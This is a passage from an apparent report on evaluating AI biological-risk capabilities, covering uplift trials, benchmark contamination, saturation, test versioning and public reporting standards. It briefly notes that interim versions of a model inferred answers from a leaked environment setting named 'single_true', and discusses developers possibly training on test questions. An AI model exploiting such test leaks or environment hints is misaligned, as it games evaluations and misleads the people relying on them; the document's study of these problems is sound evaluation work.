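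*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) responds to such difficulties by rejecting statistical power as a goal. It reports a pilot with volunteers and argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But developers do make yes-or-no decisions about safeguards, and a description of a few people can't show how often AI determines whether someone succeeds. A study can combine a statistical test with detailed records, as the Active Site trial did. Its notebooks later allowed Rodriguez and colleagues to recount the participants who had chosen the right DNA fragments.

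The control group must not use AI, or the study will underestimate AI's effect. Suppose that 30% of technicians can rescue a failed experiment without AI and 50% can with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, its success rate rises to 35%, and the measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 15. Hong and colleagues provided the laptops and phones, blocked AI tools and messaging, and kept the groups in separate rooms. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group, which had internet access, admitted to occasional AI use. Removing them from the analysis didn't change the conclusions. Removing people who break the rules is best as a secondary check, since they may be the ones who are struggling, and excluding them can make the groups unequal.

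Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so researchers can't blind them, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Researchers can still blind the people who assess the results. In the Active Site trial, two coordinators who weren't assessors collected samples from both groups and mixed them before anyone assessed them.

Finally, dropout can bias the results. If the people who struggle most with AI leave, the success rate among the remaining AI users will be too high. The Active Site trial lost 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group through early departure or low attendance, which is reassuringly even. The choice of whom to count still affected one result. With everyone included, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among people who attended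 nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The first comparison is more trustworthy because it keeps the groups that randomisation created.

### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. "No significant difference" was the correct result to report, but it doesn't mean AI had no effect.

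After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a confirmed finding. The upper end of the interval still suggests that an average benefit much larger than 2.6 times is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

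People with AI also got further through the tasks. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But people who used the models more did no better on that task than people who used them less, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach hands-on skills better than text does.

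### What the computer-based study found

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions, written problems and coding tasks from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and the experts scored 22.2%.

The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure, but the paper reports it as novices becoming 4.16 times more accurate with AI. Their accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The gap between the two measures grows as success becomes more common. If novices had started at 50% accuracy, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have taken them to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) makes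 the same mistake in its table of uplift studies, which lists the figure as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy.

The quality control was looser than in the laboratory trial. Of the 57 participants, 47 had technical training and mostly did one coding or design task each. Only the other ten, who had no science background, took the six written tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Alternation keeps differences in ability between people from biasing the comparison, but someone may learn from the AI on one task and use that knowledge on the next one without it. The researchers logged AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out its use elsewhere. They considered cheating unlikely because most people who took the written tests were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers.

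Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a design task on which novices without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%. Both groups had received the published paper containing the main method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding information to reading it. If so, the benefit of AI depends heavily on what the control group already has. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less certain.

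### Why the two results can both be right

The two studies measured different things:

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hands-on tasks | Questions, designs and code |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest task |
| Success | Completing all three core tasks | Giving correct answers or designs |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

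On a written test, a novice may only have to recognise a good answer from the model and copy it down, but in a laboratory the novice also has to carry it out. Suppose AI raises the share of people who make a sound plan from 30% to 60%, but only 10% of those people have the manual skill to complete it. The share who finish then rises from 3% to 6%. In a trial with 75 people per group, about two would succeed without AI and four or five with it, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. The same benefit can therefore produce a large effect on written plans and a non-significant result in the laboratory.

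Novices may also get less out of a model than it can offer. In the computer-based study, language models working alone often beat novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with AI. In the laboratory trial, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and novices lacked the knowledge to notice. An experienced biologist might have caught those mistakes, so neither study shows how much AI helps experts.

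A study could find out how much of the gap comes from manual work by giving the same people a written test and a practical one. The institute could ask technicians to diagnose a spoiled experiment in writing and then to rescue it, with half of them using AI for both steps. If the AI users wrote better diagnoses than the others but rescued no more experiments, the obstacle would be the manual work.

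### The small trial in the Beam report

In Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3, ten novices used each model and had five hours to plan the virology task. An outside firm and subject experts prepared a weighted rubric, and one expert marked the plans. Everyone used a model, so Reflection could hide which one each person had. This is an advantage over studies that compare AI with no AI.

Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. The averages were 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, but most of the difference came from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1.

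Discarding the high score would be wrong, though, because decisions about misuse often depend on rare successes, and one person in ten who gets much further than the rest could matter more than the average. But ten people are too few to show how rare such a result is. One high score in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 39%, and none in ten with a rate of up to about 26%. The trial therefore provides little evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3.

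Reflection acknowledges the small sample and the outlier but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because it had no group without AI. The zeros suggest that most novices struggled to write a good plan in five hours with either model. But if novices without AI would all have scored zero, even the few points in these groups could be uplift. Reflection also excluded one person who didn't finish. Reporting which group each excluded person belonged to lets readers check whether the exclusion favoured one group.

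### When the models change faster than the studies

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and identified nine recurring problems. Most were familiar from other trials, such as finding the right participants and choosing a suitable control. They rated only one problem, unannounced changes to the model during the study, as specific to language models. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update.

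New models also appeared during both of the larger studies. In the Active Site trial, everyone in the AI group got access to them at the same time, so the comparison between groups remained fair. But the result applies to a changing set of models, not any single one. Developers could keep a fixed version available throughout a study, a possible solution that Paskov and colleagues describe. If they don't, researchers can at least record which version produced each answer.

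Participants also change, since a person who has never used a chatbot may get little from one today and much more after six months of practice. The control group is also hard to define when search engines include AI summaries. If researchers let the control group use whatever AI is already common, the measured benefit of each new model may look small while people's total ability keeps rising. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that researchers state exactly which technology they are comparing the new model with. Researchers could also keep one AI-free group as a fixed reference across a series of studies.

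A large trial costs millions of dollars and goes out of date when the next model appears, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a blog post that discusses a proposal by SecureBio's Jasper Götting. He suggests recording where a model helped or misled people during a trial, then finding or writing benchmark questions about the same points. If the Active Site models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments, for example, evaluators could test every new model on choosing fragments for a harmless assembly. A better score would suggest that the new model removes that obstacle, but only another trial could show whether more people would finish the work.

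## Keeping a test valid over time: leaks, saturation and retirement

A test that passes every check at release can still give misleading results a year later, because new models may have trained on its questions or become so good that nearly all of them pass.

### How answers reach a model

Contamination usually happens without anyone cheating. A team publishes its questions for others to use, a web crawler copies them into training data, and the next model learns the answers. Developers can filter out exact copies, but a filter that looks for matching text will usually miss a paraphrase in a forum post.

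Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five routes by which a model can reach an answer without using the ability under test:

- The model trains on the question itself, in its original wording or a paraphrase.
- The model trains on the document from which the writer took the question.
- The question asks for a prediction, but the outcome became public before the model's training ended.
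- The model trains on so many similar questions that it learns the pattern instead of the reasoning.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for example in a leftover file or on the web.

Keeping the questions private blocks only the first route. The second is especially hard to block in biology, because a careful question writer cites a published source for each answer, and the model has probably trained on that source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one way to address this. For a test named TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, and changed several steps of any that came from a publication. The second route matters to a team that claims to measure reasoning, but not to an institute that only wants correct advice, even if the model remembers it from a paper.

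OpenAI found an example of the last route in one of its protein tests. The model saw five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one would, from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". A guess would then be right one time in five. GPT-6 Astra itself scored 0%, so the hint didn't inflate its result, but the flaw contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

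Answers can also leak through web access. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a published set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, some of which require searching for information. An agent could come across the answers while it searches, so evaluators should check its transcripts for visits to the dataset's page.

### Canary strings and reworded questions

A canary string is a unique run of characters that a team adds to every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the string, and a model that does so has probably trained on a page that contained it. Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, have none.

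Finding a canary string is good evidence of a leak, but its absence doesn't rule one out, because someone may have copied a question into a forum post without the string. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a fairness test for AI agents, uses the same string for its public files and its private questions. A match therefore points to a leak of the private questions only if the developer never had access to the public files, which is hard to establish. A separate string for the private questions would make the source of a match clearer.

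Another check is to reword the questions and see whether the score drops. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, tested this check by training four language models on school mathematics questions from a public benchmark. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on those questions in their original wording than on questions the models hadn't trained on, and 19 points higher on paraphrases the models had never seen. A team that compared the original and reworded versions would find a gap of about 6 points and miss roughly three-quarters of the inflation. The 95% interval for the missed share is wide, from 50% to 113%, but even at the lower end the check would miss half of the inflation.

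The result comes from mathematics, but a model that has memorised a biological fact should also recall it when the question is reworded. LABBench2 includes some reworded literature questions from the original LAB-Bench, so a model that has learned the old answers would still have an advantage on them.

Writing new questions of the same type is a stronger check. Opoku and Banahene describe GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems that match an older public set in style and difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some families of models and hardly at all for others. But *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that statistical tests for contamination can mislead if the model has seen the comparison set or the two sets differ too much. For example, if the new questions were harder, a model that had never seen the original test would look contaminated.

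### Comparing public with private scores

Suppose the institute picks 100 of its 200 troubleshooting questions at random, publishes them and keeps the other 100 private. A year later, the model passes 60 of the public questions and 50 of the private ones, for a total of 110. The standard error of the 10-point gap is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 7.0 points

The 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the gap could be due to chance or to a serious leak. The institute would need about 385 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 points.

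If a model scores 10 points higher on the public half of a test than on the private half, evaluators can use the existing questions to investigate by testing an older model whose training ended before the public half was published. If the older model shows the same gap, the public questions are probably just easier. A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, because it would appear if both halves had leaked or if the model had trained on the sources behind all the questions.

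SecureBio combines several of these protections, according to its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It holds back some tasks from its evaluations and doesn't share them with any outside organisation. It regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the rest, adds canary strings, and checks whether any tasks have become public. When it runs its other private tasks for a developer, it doesn't share the solutions or scoring details. Developers get only summary scores, so they can't identify the tasks their model failed and train it on those. SecureBio also forbids them to train on any part of its tests.

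Withholding the answers is important because a company that hosts its own model receives the questions whenever someone tests the model. Outsiders can't easily confirm that the company never reuses the questions, but they are less useful for training without answers. When SecureBio reports only summary scores, nobody outside it can make the paired comparisons that detect small differences between models. An independent reviewer could make these comparisons if SecureBio shared the question-by-question results in confidence.

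No method detects every kind of leak, so a report of "no contamination found" means little without details of the search. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that teams record what kind of exposure they looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated their method and how they analysed false alarms. Teams should also record how long the test had been public before the model's training ended.

### Related sequences in protein and genome tests

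Developers of specialised biological models usually train them on part of a dataset and test them on the rest. If they split the dataset at random, close relatives of the test sequences end up in the training data. Suppose a dataset contains brightness measurements for 100 variants of each of ten fluorescent proteins. After a random split, almost every test variant has a nearly identical variant in the training data, so a model can do well by copying that variant's brightness, even though it might fail on an eleventh protein.

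In a similarity-based split, the team groups sequences that are more alike than a set cut-off, then assigns each whole group to either training or testing. In this example, it could train the model on eight of the proteins and test it on the other two. No cut-off is perfect, because some proteins have similar shapes despite very different sequences. In genomes, holding out a whole chromosome still leaves similar genes on other chromosomes and in related species.

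Outsiders can judge the split between training and test data if the team publishes how similar each test sequence is to its closest match in the training data. The team should also publish the score of a simple program that copies the closest match's value, to show how much of the model's score could come from recognizing related sequences.

Even a good split covers only the data that the team controls. Many protein models start from large public databases, and Fahsbender, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Evaluation of AI Models in Biology*, warn that it is often difficult to trace a model's training data. Blind prospective tests avoid much of this problem. In CASP, a long-running assessment of protein structure prediction, participants predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Participants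 may still benefit from published data on related proteins. Fahsbender and colleagues credit CASP with driving the advances that produced AlphaFold.

OpenAI now uses unpublished laboratory data in a similar way. In one test, a model gets measurements for about half of 411 mutations of the human protein SHP2 and predicts the rest. OpenAI kept well-studied mutations out of the half to be predicted. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect, below the provisional threshold of 0.60. All the mutations are in one protein, so even a high score would only show that a model can fill gaps in that protein's data.

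The strongest evidence comes from making a model's new designs in a laboratory and measuring them, because the model cannot have learned results that did not yet exist. OpenAI retired a DNA design test that used other models' predictions as the answer key. A higher score might have meant only that the tested model had learned to imitate those models' mistakes.

### Saturation and false ceilings

Models can saturate a test quickly. Ho and Berg found this with public biology benchmarks, on which most models were still below expert level in early 2023.

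Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can honestly reach. If 20 of the invented test's 200 keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Models at 88% and 90% may therefore both be at the limit. A score of 96% would be suspicious, because the model must have matched at least 12 wrong keys, perhaps after training on them.

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are still rising. SecureBio (2026) measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's Codex software. GPT-6 Astra reached 57.8% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61% in November. The test can still distinguish between models, but there are no higher human scores to compare them with, because GPT-5.5 had already outscored every expert who took it.

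Scores are much closer together on a test in which agents investigate biological data. As of November 5, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 all have 79.3%. These percentages are consistent with 270 attempts per model. Even if the attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the order of the top five could be due to chance.

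The remaining fifth of the tasks may be very hard, or some may be faulty. To find out, evaluators can check which tasks each model fails. If the models fail different tasks, the tasks are solvable. If they all fail the same ones, specialists should solve those tasks without the answer key, as in the original validation, to determine whether the error is in the models' answers or in the key.

Noisy measurements also limit how well a protein model can score. If two sets of measurements of the same proteins correlate at 0.81, even a perfect model would correlate at only about 0.9 (√0.81) with either set. A team should therefore check how well such sets agree before deciding that its model has stopped improving. Fahsbender and colleagues suggest that when very different methods level off at the same point, the field may need more data or new kinds of data.

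Counting refusals as successes can make a test look saturated when it isn't. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, GPT-6 Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.3%), got 6 wrong, and refused or only partly answered the other 16 for safety reasons. Counting those 16 as successes raises the score to 90.0%. OpenAI believes the test could be saturated, but the higher score assumes that the model could have answered all 16 correctly.

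### Versions and bridging studies

A score needs a version number as well as a test name, and the number should show whether old scores are still comparable.

| Change | Version | Effect on old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a spelling mistake that can't affect an answer | 1.0 to 1.0.1 | None |
| Correcting a key or removing a faulty question | 1.0 to 1.1 | The team re-marks saved answers from all models and experts |
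| Replacing questions or changing the answer format | 1.0 to 2.0 | Not comparable without a bridging study |

The change log should give the date and reason for each change, the questions it affected and the scores before and after. After a major change, the team needs to run old models again, which is possible only if it can still access them. Partial results can distort a ranking, so Edison Scientific, which maintains LABBench2, includes a model in its overall ranking only if it has results for at least 14 of the 15 parts.

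A bridging study runs the same models on the old and new versions of a test. When Laurent and colleagues compared LABBench2 with its predecessor, scores were 26 to 46 points lower on the new version, depending on the model and type of task. Because the drop varied so much, subtracting a fixed number from an old score won't convert it to a new one.

A simple conversion uses both the average and the spread of scores:

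new score = M₂ + (s₂ ÷ s₁) × (old score − M₁)

M₁ and M₂ are the models' average scores on the old and new versions, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Suppose ten models average 45% on the old troubleshooting test and 30% on the new one, with standard deviations of 10 and 8 points. The old threshold of 50% then corresponds to 34% on the new version. If the team kept the threshold at 50%, it could wrongly conclude that a model lacked the capability.

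The ten models should vary widely in ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 57.7% on its second version, but the two versions may not be equally hard for other models. The formula may also be wrong for people. If the new version requires opening unusual files, it may be much harder for models than for biologists, so at least some experts should take it too. If the two versions share questions, the team should check that these haven't leaked, because newer models will do unusually well on leaked questions and distort the conversion.

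### When to retire a test

A team should write its retirement rules before it needs them. For example, it might retire a test when the best three models come within 5 points of the ceiling in two successive rounds, or when a leak affects more questions than the team can replace.

Without such rules, retiring tests can make results look less alarming. GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level of biological capability. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may be saturated. If it retired them without replacing them, the result would drop from three out of four to one out of two, even though the model hadn't changed. Reporting old and new tests together for at least one release would prevent this confusion. For its Critical level, OpenAI published results from two retiring tests alongside results from their replacements.

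A saturated test can still help rule out a capability in weaker systems, so a team may want to keep it for small models.

### Private or public questions

Private questions are harder to leak, but fewer people can find their mistakes. FutureHouse was able to audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that private testing depends on a trusted third party, which creates bottlenecks.

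A team can get some of the benefits of both public and private questions by writing two matched sets together and publishing one, as *Excess Separability* recommends. If outsiders find that 8% of the public keys are wrong, the private set probably has a similar error rate, because the same people wrote and checked both sets. The team can then estimate the private set's ceiling and decide whether to pay for another review. It can also publish private questions when it retires them, so outsiders can check old results.

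Hazardous questions have to stay private even after retirement, but the team can publish a matched set on harmless topics and let a few trusted specialists review the hazardous questions. Errors in the answer key for the harmless set are a weaker guide to errors in the private one, however, because fewer specialists can check a key on a sensitive subject.

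## Records and reports that an outsider can check

A specialist who reviews a team's private questions still can't confirm the team's score without seeing the answers, the marks and the decisions behind it. Readers of a published report have even less information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses examples from other industries to show why a company's own summary isn't enough. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Records of the answers, marks and decisions can expose fraud as well as honest mistakes, which are probably more common.

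### Three layers of evidence

A team can keep the evidence for a score in three layers. The public report gives the result and enough about the method for readers to judge it. The restricted technical file holds details that a qualified reviewer needs but that would spoil the test or help someone cause harm if the team published them. The raw records are the original answers, marks and logs, from which a reviewer can work out the score again. For the invented troubleshooting test, the layers might contain the following:

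| | Public report | Restricted technical file | Raw records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Number of questions on each topic, version number, one example | Every question, answer key and rubric in the version used | All earlier versions, with the date and author of each change |
| Model | Exact version, active safeguards, main settings | Full prompts, scaffold code, and prompts the team tried and rejected | Every request and response, with its time |
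| Grading | Number and experience of graders, kappa, rule for settling disputes | Training results and the check on blinding | Each grader's first mark for each answer, and every later change |
| Experts | Number, recruitment, time allowed, pay, 100 passes | Experience by topic, instructions they received | Their written answers, without names |
| Exclusions | How many answers or runs the team left out, and why | A list of them, with who decided and when | The excluded answers themselves |
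| Deviations | Changes to the pre-registered plan that could affect the result | The dated plan and every change to it | Notes from when the team agreed each change |
| Result | 110 out of 200, interval, threshold, conclusion | Analysis code and results for each question | The code's output on the day of the analysis |
| Sign-off | Who approved the report, and any dissent | What each person checked before approving | Signed and dated approvals |

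The public report should also explain what the test is for. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state the intent of an evaluation and the context of use it should inform. For the invented test, the report needs only one sentence saying that the institute wants to know whether junior staff could take routine questions to the model instead of to senior colleagues. Anyone who later wants to use the 55% in a safety decision can then see that the team designed the test for something else.

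A reviewer must be able to trace a published number back through each layer of records. For the published total of 110, the reviewer should find a list of the questions that the model passed and, for each one, the graders' original marks, the saved answer and the log of the run that produced it. If the team kept only the final marks, the reviewer can repeat the addition but can't check the grading.

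Checking a sample is often enough. For the invented model's true score to fall below the threshold of 100, at least 11 of its 110 passes would have to be wrong. In that case, a random sample of 26 passes would include at least one wrong pass more than 95% of the time. A biologist who traces 26 randomly chosen passes back to the saved answers and finds them all correct has good evidence that grading errors didn't decide the outcome. The biologist has to choose the sample after the team has frozen its records. If the team had ruled the capability out, the biologist would need to sample the failed answers instead.

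This check can't detect runs that the team never recorded. If the team made five runs and saved only the best, that run's files wouldn't show the other four. The team can guard against this by numbering each run in a shared log before the run starts. A reviewer can also look at records made by someone else, such as the model provider's invoice, because five runs use about five times as many tokens as one.

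### A reporting standard with 28 criteria

STREAM is a standard for the public layer. Its eight authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a report on the invented test would include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and the decision it informs, the 50% threshold, one question with an answer |
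| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote and checked the rubric, who graded and how well they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | The score, its interval, the number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the experts were, how they scored, what time and resources they had |
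| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, any disagreement about it |

Which of the 28 criteria apply depends on the test. Three apply only to human graders, three only to autograders, and two only to tests without a human baseline. The invented test has human graders and an expert baseline, so its report would have to meet 23 criteria.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further requirements for full credit. For thresholds, the minimum is to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. A report that stated only that "a low score would be strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot" would partially satisfy the criterion and earn half a point. To earn the full point, it would also have to state that "low" means below 50%, that this figure comes from the experts' score, and that the team chose it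 before the run. A report that doesn't meet the minimum earns no points for that criterion. Under the standard, a report is insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion, so a high total alone is not enough.

Information counts only if it appears in the model report. A developer that uses a public benchmark gets no credit for the expert scores in the benchmark's original paper unless the model report repeats them. This rule makes reports longer, but readers don't have to search several documents and guess which version of a test each one describes.

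The last group includes details that developers may not think to publish. Developers should say how much time the responsible team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. They should also predict how much performance might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months. If they plan to release the model's weights, they should add a prediction for the next 12 to 24 months. These predictions are uncertain, but they are useful when a model is just below a threshold, because a modest improvement could take it over.

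STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, so a bad evaluation can get full marks. A developer that never compared its autograder with human graders can earn the full point by briefly explaining why it didn't. The invented test could also earn full marks if every question came from a popular troubleshooting guide, as long as the report said so. Readers would then know about the problem.

Readers can't always tell when a report leaves something out. A developer that changes a benchmark's recommended method has to disclose the change, but a reader who doesn't know about the change can't lower the report's score for omitting it. The standard acknowledges this problem, and only someone with access to the restricted file or the raw records can detect such omissions. The standard's first version covers only benchmarks, so red-team exercises and uplift studies need additional reporting.

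### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard, so the grades show how far ordinary practice already matched it. They were also among the most detailed reports at the time, and other companies had published much less or nothing.

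For most of the tests, two analysts independently looked for the passages that met each part of a criterion, chose a grade and wrote down their reasons. All three of the study's authors then discussed the grades and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Finally, they sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. Because time was short, only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, though all three authors discussed it afterwards.

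The procedure is careful, but all three researchers had helped write the standard, so their agreement can't show that people who had no part in writing it would give the same grades. The paper's main text also doesn't report kappa or a similar measure of how well the analysts agreed before their discussions, although the standard calls for one when people grade a test.

Of the 23 criteria in the study's summary, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were met only partly, and 7 were not met at all. These totals make the reports look better than they were, because they count the best result for each criterion across all tests and reports. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

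Some omissions would have been easy to fix. For the virology test, the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals but left out expert scores, which the other two reports included without intervals. Secrecy can't easily explain either omission, since a competitor had published the same kind of information. The study recommends that developers copy one another's best practices. It also found that the o3 report clearly explained a change to one test's answer format but not the choice of format for the virology test, which hid o3's improvement.

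The seven unmet criteria included an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. The lack of examples matters most for private tests. The Claude report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or making plans, or how detailed the answers had to be.

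Developers may have had reasons for some of these omissions. An example question could reveal something sensitive, and a company that weighs many kinds of evidence may find it hard to say exactly which results would have changed its decision. The study suggests that such a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would do so, without binding itself to them. This would have answered thezvi's later question about what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2.

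### Model reports from 2026

An informal comparison with some 2026 reports, without a second analyst or comments from the companies, suggests that reporting has improved in places. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, from May, lists the temperature, other sampling settings, token limit and system prompt for each model it compares. These details cover much of the elicitation criterion, which none of the three 2025 reports fully met. Meta also gives refusal rates, the number of questions in most of its biology tests and 95% intervals for the models' scores.

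The biology and chemistry chapter also has no example questions, and it doesn't name the model that graded the open-ended answers on BioLP-Bench. It compares the models with human experts on several tests but doesn't give the number of experts. For three of those tests, it lists the experts' scores with a margin of error of ±0.0. No sample of people can give a margin of zero, so probably nobody calculated one.

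Because Meta published its intervals, readers can check its conclusion that the model consistently performs at or below the level of three similar open models. On BioLP-Bench, Meta's model scored 17.7% (±2.7) and Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5% (±2.3). If the two results are independent, the margin of error for the difference is:

√(2.7² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.5 points

The difference is 5.2 points, so Meta's model probably did better than Qwen3-Coder on this test, but it was well behind gpt-oss-120b, which scored 25.0%. The result is consistent with Meta's broader argument that releasing the model adds little to what people can already get, but not with the claim that the model did no better than any of the three other models.

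Anthropic's September report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results for the final snapshots unless otherwise noted, and each section names the configuration tested. The report also separates the automated biological tests relevant to the CB-1 level from those relevant to CB-2, which helps readers connect a score to a threat model. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about its judgement that the model falls short of CB-2.

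Some developers also publish dated change logs, which none of the 28 criteria requires. Six days after publishing its report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected its description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Someone who tried to reproduce the result with the 1M limit might have got a lower score.

OpenAI listed six changes to its GPT-6 Astra report within a month of publication. One corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark after OpenAI found that it had misconfigured the test. The entry omits the old scores and any explanation of the mistake, so a reader without a saved copy of the original report can't tell how much the scores changed. A better entry would include the old and new scores, the cause of the mistake and any effect on the conclusions.

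### Information hazards and reporting tiers

Some of the details that an outsider needs could also help someone cause harm. This risk from publishing true information is called an information hazard. A report can also create an attention hazard by drawing people's attention to a dangerous possibility they hadn't considered. But if developers leave out too much, outsiders can't find mistakes, and a company can use security as an excuse to hide a weak test.

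Frontier Model Forum proposes three reporting tiers, based on discussions among its member companies and with outside experts:

| Tier | Who has access | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations, full results of public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers | Detailed threat models, methods and interpretation, techniques for improving the model's performance |
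| Private | The developer, and evaluators or agencies that need the information | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

These tiers group information by how risky it is to share, whereas the three layers of evidence group it by how detailed it is. The raw records of the invented test contain nothing dangerous, so the institute could publish most of them when it retires the questions. But even a single sentence explaining how to exploit a model's unfixed weakness belongs in the private tier. The Forum allows wider sharing once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

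The right tier can depend on the result. Developers should normally name the models they tested, but the Forum advises against it if the results would point people to an exploitable weakness. This exception is sensible, but it creates two problems. If a developer omits a detail it usually publishes, readers may guess that the result was alarming. The developer may also be tempted to call an embarrassing result hazardous. The developer could reduce both problems by agreeing with an outside reviewer, before the run, which results would justify withholding which details.

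Some experts argue that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. Such a report is likely to reveal less that is dangerous, and readers need to check that the test would have detected the capability. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Outsiders could then check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability more easily than a claim that it has one.

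The two sets of recommendations partly conflict on elicitation. STREAM asks for a detailed public account of prompts, tools and limits, with exceptions for sensitive details. The Forum recommends sharing most details of how evaluators improve a model's performance only within trusted networks, because those details could help people misuse the model, though it notes that many experts would prefer to publish them. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could publish their general methods and the hours they spent. Reviewers could use the hours to judge the team's effort, but they would need to see the prompts to check whether the team overlooked an obvious one.

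Both recommend publishing an example question with any hazardous parts removed. In a model example from STREAM, notes on the number of steps and their approximate length replace the sensitive passages. The example also places the question's difficulty at the 54th percentile of the test. Readers can see what kind of task it is and how long an answer must be, but they can't check whether the answer is right. A developer could still choose an unusually impressive or harmless question, so it would be better if an outside reviewer picked one at random.

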